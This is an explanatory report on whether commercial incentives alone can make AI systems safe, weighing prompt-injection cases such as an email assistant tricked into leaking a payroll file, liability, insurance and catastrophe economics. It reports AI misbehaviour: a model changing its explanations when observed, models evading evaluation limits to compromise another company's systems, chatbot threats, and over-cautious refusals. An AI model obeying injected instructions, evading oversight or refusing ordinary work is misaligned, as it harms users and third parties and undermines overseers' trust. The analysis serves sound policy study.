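# Whether market incentives alone can make AI systems robust and safe

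## The question and its basic terms

Market incentives for AI safety are the commercial reasons a company has to make its AI systems reliable, hard to hijack and easy to supervise. Customers prefer products that work, and a company known for failures sells less. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that economists who study product safety generally accept that such incentives exist. The dispute is over whether these incentives can make AI systems safe without help from the law, and whether they leave anything useful for governments, charities and universities to pay for. The answer matters in practice because a researcher who spends three years on a problem that companies would have solved anyway has mostly wasted that time.

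### A hostile message in the inbox

An office email assistant illustrates most of the problem. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) describes one that belongs to a user called Alice. The software first indexes her mailbox by converting every subject line, message and attachment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that it can later find items on a similar subject. When Alice asks for a reply to Bob, the assistant searches the index and gives the results to a language model along with Bob's message, and the model writes a draft. Alice can either read each draft before it goes out or let the assistant send the mail itself, which is faster but requires her to trust it not to make mistakes.

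Suppose Bob wants information from Alice's mailbox. He sends her an ordinary-looking message with a hidden instruction for her AI assistant, such as to find the latest payroll file and attach it to the reply. The instruction can do damage at two stages, first by steering the search towards the payroll file and then by steering the text that the model writes. If Alice lets the assistant send email without her approval, it will send the file before she has seen anything.

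Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system obeys the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes it as social engineering, which means tricking someone into handing over what an attacker would otherwise have to steal, and stresses that the instructions come from a third party. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022 and explains why the attack works. Developers combine their own instructions and untrusted text in a single prompt, then treat the model's answer as if there were a firm boundary between the two, which current language models do not enforce.

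Attacks like Bob's are possible against real products. In 2025 Microsoft confirmed a flaw known as EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails, files and chats. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, explains that malicious instructions cause the system to fetch private data and write it into the web address of a link, which sends the data to the attacker's server when someone clicks. He had already seen this pattern in a dozen products. He argues that the danger arises wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. Alice's assistant has all three by design and would be of little use without them.

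In October 2026 the email security company Barracuda described phishing emails that contain a visible lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the AI that summarises the inbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes one example from the research, an invoice with hidden text telling the AI to add a false "priority action" that changed a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and it has a commercial interest in publicising such attacks.

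Two kinds of protection would help Alice. The first is robustness, which is how well a system keeps behaving as intended on unusual inputs or under deliberate attack. Testers commonly measure resistance to attack by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system do what the attacker wanted. The second is oversight tools, software that lets people watch, check, understand or stop what an AI system does. Examples include the screen on which Alice approves each draft and a log of the files the assistant opened. Robustness makes Bob's line less likely to work, and the approval screen gives Alice a chance to catch it if it does.

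An alignment tax is the usefulness, speed or money given up to make an AI system safer. Askell and colleagues describe the idea without using the term. In their examples, a speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but less useful for getting people places, and a company that spends extra months on testing may lose its lead over rivals. The tax can also be negative, when the safer system is the more useful one. People who think this is common often point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Raters tend to like helpful and inoffensive answers, so the same training can improve both sales and safety, at least where what people rate highly is also good for them.

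### Who loses money

Suppose Alice works for an accountancy firm, and the payroll file belongs to one of its clients. Four parties now have a stake in the leak. The provider is the company that develops the general AI model and sells access to it. The accountancy firm is a downstream firm, a business that builds the provider's model into its own product or operations. The client paid the accountancy firm to keep its books. The client's employees, whose salaries and bank details were in the file, bought nothing from the other three and may never have heard of the assistant.

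The accountants face an angry client and an expensive fortnight. The client may have to explain the leak to its staff, who may spend months dealing with fraud. The provider's loss is much less clear. It loses something if the accountants blame the model and switch to another, or if news of the leak spreads, but very little if they blame their own settings, the employee who turned off the approval screen, or Bob. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that responsibility for harm is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and that outsiders find it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice. The party best placed to make the model robust may therefore lose the least from the leak.

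Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, offer a formula that shows which of these losses a buyer will count. They write the value of an AI investment to the firm making it as

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the firm's expected (average) return, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely it may vary), and λ measures how much the firm dislikes that variation. Suppose the accountants' assistant has an expected return of $100,000 a year with a standard deviation of $40,000, and λ is 0.5. The assistant is then worth $80,000 to them. A more robust assistant with the same expected return and half the standard deviation is worth $90,000, so they should be willing to pay up to $10,000 more for it, and that extra $10,000 is the market incentive for robustness.

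This incentive can fail in two ways. First, the accountants will pay the $10,000 only if they can tell that the second assistant is more robust, and often they cannot. Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that the seller knows more about the product's quality than the buyer can check. Askell and colleagues compare it to aviation software, whose safety passengers cannot judge directly. Bengio and colleagues list what AI developers know but seldom publish in full, including their training data, the safety problems found during development and the results of internal tests. Second, sometimes neither the buyer nor the provider knows how safe a model is. A provider that overestimates its own model's safety will spend too little on improving it, even when acting in good faith.

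The sum also omits the employees' losses. As Tomei and colleagues point out, E(X) covers the firm's private returns and leaves out costs to others unless someone deliberately adds them. Such a cost is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. *Adam Smith meets AI doomers* illustrates this with a noisy bakery. Every customer might prefer a quieter street, but one customer's purchase makes no audible difference to the noise, and a bakery that spends nothing on soundproofing can sell its bread for less. A baker and a few neighbours might be able to negotiate, but the employees in the payroll file cannot, because they do not know about the risk until their data are gone.

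### Three kinds of harm

Sorting harms by who suffers them helps clarify this debate. Much of the confusion comes from treating "safety" as one good that markets either supply or don't.

Some harms from AI systems affect the buyers, such as wrong answers, leaked secrets and embarrassment in front of clients. One example is a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026. Knutsson reports in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* that from 21 January the assistant summarised emails in users' Drafts and Sent folders even where the sender had labelled them confidential. There was no attacker, and Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. Any trouble the bug caused affected paying customers, who could complain or switch to another product.

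The word "externality" covers several kinds of harm to third parties. In the payroll case, the client's employees suffer from the same fault as the accountants, so a provider that fixes it to please the accountants also protects the employees. Askell and colleagues give a similar example, a recall of Volkswagen cars with a possible brake defect that endangered pedestrians as well as the people inside. In other cases the buyer suffers nothing, or even wants the harm. Bengio and colleagues mention customers who make sexual images of people without their consent. Customer demand doesn't protect those victims and may well make matters worse. Diffuse harms, such as the spread of misinformation, fall between these two kinds. Brookings' *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* argues that companies will give too little weight to risks to society and democracy because those risks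 do not directly affect profit.

Catastrophic harms are so large or so hard to reverse that no one can repair or compensate for them afterwards. Askell and colleagues imagine a system trained towards a faulty goal and then built into critical infrastructure. A disaster like that would also hurt the company and its customers, so it is only partly an externality, and a prudent company has some selfish reason to avoid it. But buyers normally learn which products are unsafe by watching them fail, which is a poor way to learn about failures of this size. A company can also lose only so much. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, notes that a firm's liability effectively stops at what it can pay, so the victims absorb the rest.

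An argument that works for one of these groups may fail for another. For example, proof that customers punish companies whose email assistants leak data would be strong evidence that market incentives discourage leaks, but would provide little evidence that they prevent catastrophes.

### What "alone" and "separate" mean

A company may have several financial reasons to spend on safety. Customers may choose the safer product, a bad reputation may drive away future customers, investors or staff, and the company may fear lawsuits, fines and new regulation. People in the industry sometimes call all of these market incentives. In this report, "market incentives alone" means only customers' choices and reputation, because these can influence a company without the law. A provider that fixes a flaw because it expects to be sued is responding to the law, even though its motive is financial.

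The line between market incentives and government intervention is not always clear. A large buyer that refuses any assistant without an approval screen is making a customer's choice, even if the buyer is a government department. Insurance is harder to classify. An insurer that charges less to firms with better defences is a private business acting for profit, but part of what it covers is legal liability, and that part of the premium would not exist without the courts. Reputational pressure also depends on law when a company admits to a breach only because a statute requires it to.

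"Alone" also implies that markets would produce enough safety, and they may well produce some without producing enough. Tomei and colleagues, for example, want insurers, auditors and large buyers to play a much larger role, but they explicitly do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society.

Separate safety work is safety research or engineering that governments, charities or universities fund, or that a company funds beyond what profit would justify. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), came out of such work. CAISI helped to analyse a public contest in which people tried to hijack AI agents. Several leading AI companies were partners in the project, so the same research can be separate work for one funder and product development for another. Another example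 is the UK AI Security Institute, which has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 for projects to safeguard societal systems, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Separate work inside companies is the hardest to identify, because a budget doesn't show why money was spent. The test is whether the company would still pay for the work if it cared only about profit. Askell and colleagues do not believe that any AI company cares only about profit, since companies consist of people, many of whom care how their products affect others. The paper often assumes pure profit-seeking anyway, as a worst case, but warns that treating companies this way can help to make them so.

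### Three views and where they part

The most optimistic view is that customers will not put unreliable or easily hijacked AI in charge of anything valuable, so providers must solve safety in order to grow. Tomei and colleagues come close to this view when they describe uncertainty about AI risk as a major barrier to adoption by businesses.

The opposing view is that companies will spend some money on safety, but too little unless the law corrects market incentives. Its proponents attribute the shortfall to externalities, information asymmetry and the rush to be first. Askell et al. and Bengio et al. both set out much of this reasoning.

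The remaining view is that outside safety work should focus on what companies will not do themselves. Its supporters accept much of the optimists' case, and conclude that if providers will pay to stop Bob, a charity that pays to do so may only let the providers spend less. This is substitution, where safety work paid for by one party leads another party to do less of it.

The three views part on five points, all of them open at least partly to evidence.

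1. The effect of competition. Rivals might try to outdo one another on safety as they do on price, or they might cut testing short to release first.

2. The overlap with capabilities. Some safety scores may rise simply because models become more able. Researchers measure this as capabilities correlation, how closely models' scores on a safety benchmark follow their general ability. Where it is high, separate work on that benchmark may be unnecessary, and companies have an opening for safetywashing, which is presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

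3. The record on prompt injection. Buyers suffer directly from this fault and have good reason to want it fixed, so if market incentives work anywhere they should work here.

4. What buyers reward. Customers may pay for oversight tools and for models that tell them unwelcome things, or they may prefer the assistant that sends the mail without asking and agrees with whatever they say.

5. Conduct when safety is costly. Fixing a bug that annoys customers is easy to justify to shareholders. Holding back a finished product that customers are waiting to buy is much harder.

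## The view that safe products sell

People who hold this view argue that an unreliable AI system is worth little. An accountancy firm might let an assistant that makes things up draft a birthday message, but it would be foolish to let it pay suppliers. Providers that want the more valuable work therefore have to make their systems reliable. A provider whose product fails in public may also lose customers to its rivals. Sometimes the safer system is the better product, which makes the alignment tax negative. If safety raises revenue in these ways, companies and their investors will spend far more on it than charities could. This last step is weaker than the earlier ones.

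### GPT-4 as a commercial success

In *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*, Belfield (2023), then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4 gave it a competitive advantage, because a company can't make money from a model it has had to take down. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month after six months of safety work. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, the model behind ChatGPT, to respond to requests for prohibited content and 40% more likely to answer factually. ChatGPT had passed 100 million users without OpenAI having to withdraw it. By contrast, Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days in November 2022 because it invented academic papers, and Microsoft had to remove its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because it made racist remarks.

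Belfield wanted other companies to copy four of OpenAI's measures: removing toxic material from the training data; combining RLHF with an automated check of the model's answers against a set of rules; selling access through an interface that lets the company filter answers and watch for abuse; and paying for moderation by people and software. A company could justify all four to its shareholders. The measures have drawbacks, though, and Belfield concedes that RLHF sometimes makes a model refuse or hedge out of excessive caution.

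GPT-4 is weaker evidence for this view than it seems. Its popularity can't show how much customers cared about safety, because it was also much better than its predecessor at reasoning and writing code. The percentages come from OpenAI's own tests, and OpenAI (2023) warned in GPT-4's technical report that the model was still "not fully reliable" and that users should take care where reliability matters. ChatGPT had reached its 100 million users with an even less reliable model, so there is evidently a large market for AI systems that shouldn't be trusted with important work.

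According to PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use*, even the smartest model can lose a sale if the buyer's legal, security or compliance staff won't approve it for critical work. *Making AI trustworthy does not constrain growth*, an opinion article in The Business Times, draws on conversations with large companies in Asia and likewise reports that they won't hand their data and decisions to models they distrust. It adds that testing and alignment work alone won't persuade a chief executive to connect an AI agent to payroll, because buyers also want transparency and controls. That demand could give buyers a better approval screen and tighter limits on which files an agent may open, while leaving the underlying model as easy to fool as before.

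### Sydney and the price of embarrassment

In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, attracted widespread bad publicity. Belfield recounts that it produced declarations of love and then threats in a conversation with a journalist. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of messages in a conversation, and the chatbot stopped answering questions about itself. This is an example of the reputational incentive, since bad press led to a quick change in the product.

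The rush to reach customers before Google may have caused the failure that then embarrassed Microsoft in front of those customers. Willison passed on a theory from the writer Gwern Branwen that Microsoft had licensed a model without OpenAI's RLHF training and rushed it out to beat Google. Belfield also thought that Sydney might have been an early version with incomplete safety training. This was speculation, and a commenter on the blogger Zvi's account of the episode complained that neither Microsoft nor OpenAI had ever explained what went wrong. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reports that industry insiders were still saying in September 2026 that the race for AI supremacy might be impossible to reconcile with safety.

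Microsoft could also easily survive the penalty. It kept the chatbot online and now sells companies Copilot assistants that read their email. Shorter conversations gave the model less opportunity to misbehave, but a message limit does not change how a model behaves within it. Without an explanation for the misbehavior, other developers could learn little from the episode except to avoid similar press coverage.

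OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not seem to expect careless developers to reliably lose business. In the week of GPT-4's release, he warned that other developers would not impose some of the safety limits that OpenAI did (Fortune, 2023). Such developers would be much less of a worry if customers reliably avoided them.

Companies may also find it hard to profit from being safer than their rivals. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that airlines learned that naming a fear about their own product was worse than saying nothing. If that holds for AI, a provider that talks about its superior safety may only remind customers that AI is dangerous. Observer's *As OpenAI and Anthropic Race Toward IPOs, Trust Becomes the Real Product* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that customers come to trust a pattern of behaviour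 they recognise. Customers can recognise such a pattern without reading a safety report, but only in behaviour they see.

### Behaving well and appearing to

The most important reply to the view that safe products sell is that customers reward a system that appears to do what they want, and they usually can't check whether it would still do so in a new situation or when nobody is watching. Commercial pressure should therefore be good at preventing another visible failure like Sydney, but it gives a company much less reason to study whether a model has learned to behave well only when it is watched.

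GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026 as its best-aligned system yet, shows the difference. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that on one of OpenAI's internal tests of computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4%. But in tests of Astra's ability to evade oversight, OpenAI also found its written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The model began to detect when it was being observed and changed its explanations accordingly. It still had difficulty hiding its reasoning on complex tasks, so this is a warning sign, not proof of hidden misconduct. Customers should notice the large fall in misaligned outcomes and can easily understand it, but they would find it much harder to decide how much less to pay for a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor.

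### When the safer system is the more useful one

The best case in LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* is "no tax", where a safe system performs as well as an unsafe one, so there is no reason to deploy the unsafe one. Optimists claim that the tax is often negative, meaning that the safe system performs better.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, from the software company AE Studio, argues that the significant alignment tax the field has traditionally expected looks increasingly unlikely. It cites AE Studio's survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% rejected the idea that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, and about 70% rejected the idea that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. These answers suggest that the field sees no fundamental conflict between the two goals. They don't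 establish that safety is profitable, because a researcher can think the goals are compatible and still expect alignment to be expensive.

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the "Military-Grade Engineering" of AI* offers the F-16 fighter as a precedent. Military leaders at first dismissed its designers' insistence on a light aircraft as naïve, but the lightness they saw as a handicap became an advantage. AE Studio has a stake in this argument because it works on alignment. The F-16 also benefited its buyer directly, since an air force wants a plane that outmanoeuvres the enemy. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether buyers would pay for safety features that benefit somebody else.

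Much of the disagreement comes from treating a bundle of techniques as one thing. For example, a developer could build an AI agent that predicts whether an action will work and what it will cost before taking it. The developer could also have the agent check whether the action is ethical. Suppose the planning makes the agent worth $20,000 a year more to a customer, while the ethical check slows it down and makes it worth $1,000 a year less. Together they have an alignment tax of −$19,000, meaning the agent is worth more with both than with neither. But the developer can make it worth another $1,000 a year by leaving out the check. The negative tax on the bundle therefore gives the developer no reason to include the part that protects other people.

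Some techniques can't be split in this way. If the only way to make a model follow complicated instructions also makes it less likely to go beyond them, customers will pay for both. RLHF may partly work like this. Even then, a low or negative tax on today's products is weak evidence of how large the tax will be for making far more powerful systems safe, because the easiest of those systems to build might still be dangerous.

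### Public alarm as a commercial obstacle

A bolder version of the argument relies on the public as well as customers. Suppose a company builds a system far more capable than people and can't rule out that it would kill everyone. Governments, journalists, employees and the company's own board would all have reasons to stop its release. They might act suddenly, as countries did when they largely ignored covid in February 2020 and then locked down a few weeks later. Existing safety training depends on people judging a model's output, and people can't judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to follow. A company that neglected safety might therefore build the system first but not be allowed to deploy it. Even a 50% chance of such an obstacle would make a convincing safety method extremely valuable.

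This is a good reason for a far-sighted company to invest early, but it relies largely on governments, so it is weak evidence about market incentives alone. The covid comparison is also only partly reassuring, because the response to covid was often clumsy as well as intense. A clumsy response to AI might block safe systems, or allow a dangerous one because its demonstration was convincing.

Stopping a release also doesn't prevent harm that occurs before it. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Preventing such incidents requires control over what happens inside AI companies during development, which is much harder for outsiders to supervise than released products.

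### Companies that sell safety

If safety sells, people can found companies to sell it. Apart, in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, compared more than $67 billion of yearly investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety, and urged safety researchers to make more use of commercial markets. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. A reader objected that the $67 billion already included a great deal of work on reliability, security and oversight, and the reply conceded the point. This partly supports the view that safe products sell, since companies were already paying for some safety. But it also shows that the size of the safety budget depends heavily on what one counts as safety.

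Hobbhahn argues more narrowly, in *The case for AGI safety products*, that some products are profitable and also make artificial general intelligence (AGI) meaningfully safer. He defines AGI as systems that can competently run safety research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer. His examples of such products include tools for understanding a model's inner workings and automated attacks that search for its faults. He considers the case less clear for superintelligence, meaning systems well beyond human ability. Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and he wrote the post as it prepared to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

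A safety business can seek money from many investors, while safety charities depend on a few large donors. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022, for example, ended a programme that had granted about $32 million to AI safety projects. A business also soon learns from its customers whether its product is useful, whereas a team living on grants may spend years on something nobody needs. Existing companies may not fill every profitable gap. People could pay online in the 1990s, but Stripe, whose software made it easy for developers to accept payments, did not appear until 2010. A founder who starts a useful safety company a few years early may therefore provide something the market would not have provided in time.

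The usual reply is that companies founded for safety drift towards whatever makes money. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit explicitly committed to safety, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Companies can drift in good faith, because each concession to customers or investors can seem reasonable at the time. Apart recommends taking outside investment late, so that founders keep control, and warns that a culture of rapid growth can divert a company from its purpose.

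Public benefit status may help, but there is little evidence. In a comment on *The case for AGI safety products*, a founder of the safety start-up Fulcrum Research wrote that none of its early investors had minded its status, and believed the same was true of one other start-up. Investors may not have minded because they didn't expect the status to cost them anything. OpenAI is one striking case, but most safety start-ups are too young to show whether it is typical.

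### The comparison with cybersecurity

Supporters of safety businesses often cite cybersecurity as a precedent. As break-ins became more expensive, companies paid more for protection, and a large industry developed that includes firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. A similar industry has begun to form in AI. Apart mentions Lakera, which sells protection against prompt injection and data loss. Alice's employer could buy such a product even if its AI provider did nothing, just as a payment processor can stop a fraud before it reaches the bank.

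The comparison works best for attacks like Bob's. The victim is a paying customer, and similar attacks happen often enough for buyers to learn roughly what protection is worth. These attacks also leave evidence, such as a missing file or an unexplained payment. A model that behaves well only under observation might leave none, in which case nobody would know they needed a product to deal with it.

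Laws also helped to create the demand for security. Break-ins are expensive partly because of lawsuits, fines and duties to disclose them, and some supporters of AI safety businesses openly count on new laws to make unsafe AI expensive too. The security industry is thriving, but companies that buy its protection still suffer break-ins. Its revenue measures how much they will pay to reduce the threat, but not how much of the threat remains.

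### Whom customers pay to protect

Customers seldom pay to protect strangers. In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing sexualised images of real people, including children, at users' request. xAI announced technical restrictions after California's attorney general had opened an investigation. The company may have acted for financial reasons, but the pressure came from the law rather than from users, who were getting the images they requested.

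The argument that safe products sell is therefore most convincing for harms that buyers suffer themselves and can trace to the product, such as invented facts, leaked files and embarrassing chatbots. It extends to other people when the same fault also threatens buyers, as with the employees in the payroll file, but not to the people in Grok's images or to harms spread so widely that no customer notices a personal loss. The argument is harder to apply to catastrophes. A company may have selfish reasons to avoid one, but customers can't reward it for cutting the yearly risk from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, because in most years products with either level of risk would look equally safe.

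## The view that markets underpay for safety unless law corrects them

People who hold this view agree that companies have commercial reasons to make safe products, but think those reasons are too weak when most of the loss would fall on strangers. The textbook remedies are to make the company pay for the harm or to require precautions by law. Their diagnosis holds up well, but the remedies are harder to defend, mainly because nearly all of them require someone outside the company to judge how dangerous an AI system is.

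### Why a company stops short

Bengio and colleagues argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a million people $20 each, the total loss is $20 million, but nobody would hire a lawyer to recover $20. A delayed harm may appear only after the managers who approved the product have collected their bonuses and left. And if a fraudster used one of five similar models to write a convincing letter, the victim probably can't tell which provider to blame.

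Bengio and colleagues point out that a few models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and other sectors, so a single fault can cause failures in all of them at once. A hospital choosing a model will consider how a failure would affect that hospital, but it has little reason to consider that other hospitals might fail at the same time. Even a well-informed buyer who suffers the harm directly may therefore pay too little for reliability.

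The pressure to release early may widen the gap. The report by Bengio and colleagues describes the problem but makes no policy recommendations. Other writers have tried to work out how large the gap is.

### The most a company can lose

Dean Ball, a policy analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan. He called himself a "regulation sceptic" on the 80,000 Hours podcast, but he thinks markets give companies poor incentives to prevent catastrophes. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes his example. Suppose the AI company Anthropic, worth about $800 billion, releases a model that an attacker uses to do $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic would be insolvent long before it had paid for the damage, so Ball sees little incentive for it to spend real money today to avoid such a disaster.

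Baker replies that the incentive is large but much smaller than it should be. Much of an $800 billion company's value is goodwill, which would vanish in a disaster, so he assumes that a claim of $400 billion would be enough to bankrupt it. The owners would lose no more from a larger claim. The company therefore counts a $5 trillion harm as $400 billion, or 8% of the true figure.

Now suppose that a safety measure would cut the chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. Its value is the reduction in probability multiplied by the loss:

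Value to society = 0.001 × $5,000 billion = $5 billion

Value to the company = 0.001 × $400 billion = $0.4 billion

If the measure costs $1 billion, society would gain a net $4 billion from it, but the company would lose a net $600 million. A company that cares only about profit will refuse to adopt it, even if its managers understand the risk perfectly.

The company may spend more than 8% of what it should on safety, even though it bears only 8% of the expected loss. In Baker's example, the disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance, which makes the expected loss $500 million for society and $40 million for the company. He assumes that the first dollars spent on safety do the most good, and his figures correspond to every $20 million cutting the remaining risk tenfold. The company then spends $13.3 million, while the best amount for society is $35.2 million. The company's spending removes more than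 three-quarters of the risk but leaves about $109 million in expected damage, when the best amount would leave under $9 million. (Baker gives $122 million instead of $109 million, which seems to include the company's own spending.) A company can therefore have a serious safety team and a good record of reducing risk, and still leave 12 times as much risk as it should.

These results depend heavily on the assumed 1 in 10,000 chance. If the true chance were one in a million, society's expected loss would be $5 million, and under the same rule even the first dollar of safety spending would save only 58 cents. The calculation is good evidence that companies will undervalue catastrophes, but poor evidence of how much extra they should spend. It also doesn't apply to smaller harms such as the leaked payroll file. Alice's provider could easily pay for that harm, and its incentive to prevent it is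 weak only because it may never have to pay.

### Satisfying the critics

Governments, employees and the public can all press a company to spend more on safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains why the extra spending may not make AI much safer. Redwood, which researches ways to keep untrusted AI systems under control, begins with a common picture of AI companies, in which a developer is willing to give up a certain amount of usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Anyone who wants more safety can then either get the developer to give up more usefulness or invent safety techniques that sacrifice less of it.

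Redwood thinks the picture fits a developer that shares its critics' concerns but is in a hurry, and a company whose own safety staff can threaten to quit and choose what to ask for. It fits badly when the pressure comes from people who disagree with the company about what is dangerous, because the company is then trying to satisfy them.

Suppose a provider sets aside $10 million to calm its critics. It could rebuild its internal access controls, which would prevent a third of serious incidents, though only a few engineers would notice. Or it could publish a long safety report and put a warning on every answer, which would prevent very few incidents but would be visible to legislators. A provider trying to get through a hearing might well choose the report and warnings, even though the access controls would reduce risk more.

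Redwood applies this to several kinds of pressure. Employees may be angry about the wrong things. Outside risk assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience. Legislators must choose countermeasures in advance, partly based on what outsiders can verify, while companies lobby to change the wording. A law that only capped the yearly risk of catastrophe would avoid the problem, since companies would look for the cheapest way to stay under the cap. Redwood thinks such a law is unlikely and expects that risk assessments submitted under it would be inaccurate.

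Redwood argues this from incentives and offers no data on how often it happens. The argument also applies to markets, because a company trying to please its customers spends money on what they can see. It suggests favouring safety measures that work even when a company adopts them half-heartedly, and that outsiders can check. The legal remedies differ a good deal in how well they meet these two criteria.

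### Liability

Holding companies liable for the harm they cause has an important advantage over telling them what to do. According to comments by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), liability scales automatically with the risk and leaves the choice of safeguards to the AI company, which often knows best which ones are worth the money. Liability also partly answers Redwood's worry, because a company saves much more money by preventing harm than by producing an impressive report about harm that happens anyway.

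LawAI would let businesses decide by contract who pays for harm, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract to negotiate. Alice's accountancy firm and its provider could divide the liability between them and adjust the price to match. The employees listed in the payroll file would keep their right to sue regardless of what the firms had signed.

Such suits are hard to win. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under current US law, developers are liable only if they failed to take well-established precautions that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. The field is new, so few precautions are well established, and a provider can defend itself by pointing out that its rivals were no more careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), however, argues that US courts consider what was reasonable, not just what was common, so voluntary standards, such as the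 risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, may already carry some legal weight.

Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* makes a bolder proposal, which is to put advanced AI in the legal category of ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Someone who engages in such an activity generally pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. Victims would no longer have to show which precaution the developer had skipped. They would still have to show that the developer's model caused the harm, so diffuse and untraceable harms would remain a problem.

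No liability rule can lift the $400 billion limit in Baker's example. Liability is therefore a good remedy for serious harms that can be traced to a company and that the company can afford to pay for, such as a large data leak. For catastrophes, it needs to be combined with a measure that makes the company pay beforehand.

### Insurance

An insurance premium turns a possible future loss into a yearly bill. If an insurer charges an accountancy firm $12,000 a year to cover an assistant that sends email by itself and $8,000 for one with an approval screen, the firm saves $4,000 a year by keeping the screen. That gives it a reason to keep the screen even if nobody there has heard of prompt injection.

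Insurers have sometimes made whole industries safer, because lower risks allow lower premiums, which attract customers. LawAI recounts that fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia improved firefighters' equipment and encouraged people to build in brick. Insurers later funded standards for electrical goods and crash ratings for cars, and lobbied for airbag mandates. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the twentieth century, though better roads, cars and laws also contributed.

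AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Another insurer, Mosaic, attributed insurers' reluctance to the perception that AI is too much of a "black box". Insurers have reason to fear lawsuits like that of Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer, which sued Google for $110 million, claiming that false search results had cost it $24 million in sales in 2024.

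In March 2026 HSB, a division of the insurer Munich Re, began selling AI liability insurance to small and medium-sized businesses. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that the policy covers bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. HSB's own examples include an AI-managed heating and cooling system that creates a slippery floor, a chatbot's installation guide that leads to water damage, and a brochure that copies protected material. These are ordinary business accidents with a new cause, so insurers have long experience of what they cost, but they have no comparable experience with a model that deceives its developer.

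*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes insurers' retreat mainly to information asymmetry. Insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they claim to have exist. They therefore can't tell whether customers have become careless because they are insured (moral hazard), or whether the riskiest businesses are the ones buying policies (adverse selection). CSIS adds that insurance against cyberattacks took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed the means to verify their customers' defences. They learned to charge for the risk without doing much to reduce it. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects AI insurers to act as private regulators.

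Catastrophes are even harder to insure. AI disasters may be rare and enormous, and the losses could exceed what the insurance market can absorb. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for natural disasters. Investors in these bonds receive generous interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Each AI developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its safety practices, so a careful developer would pay less. This would help only if someone could score those practices reliably and investors put up enough money to cover a meaningful share of a $5 trillion loss.

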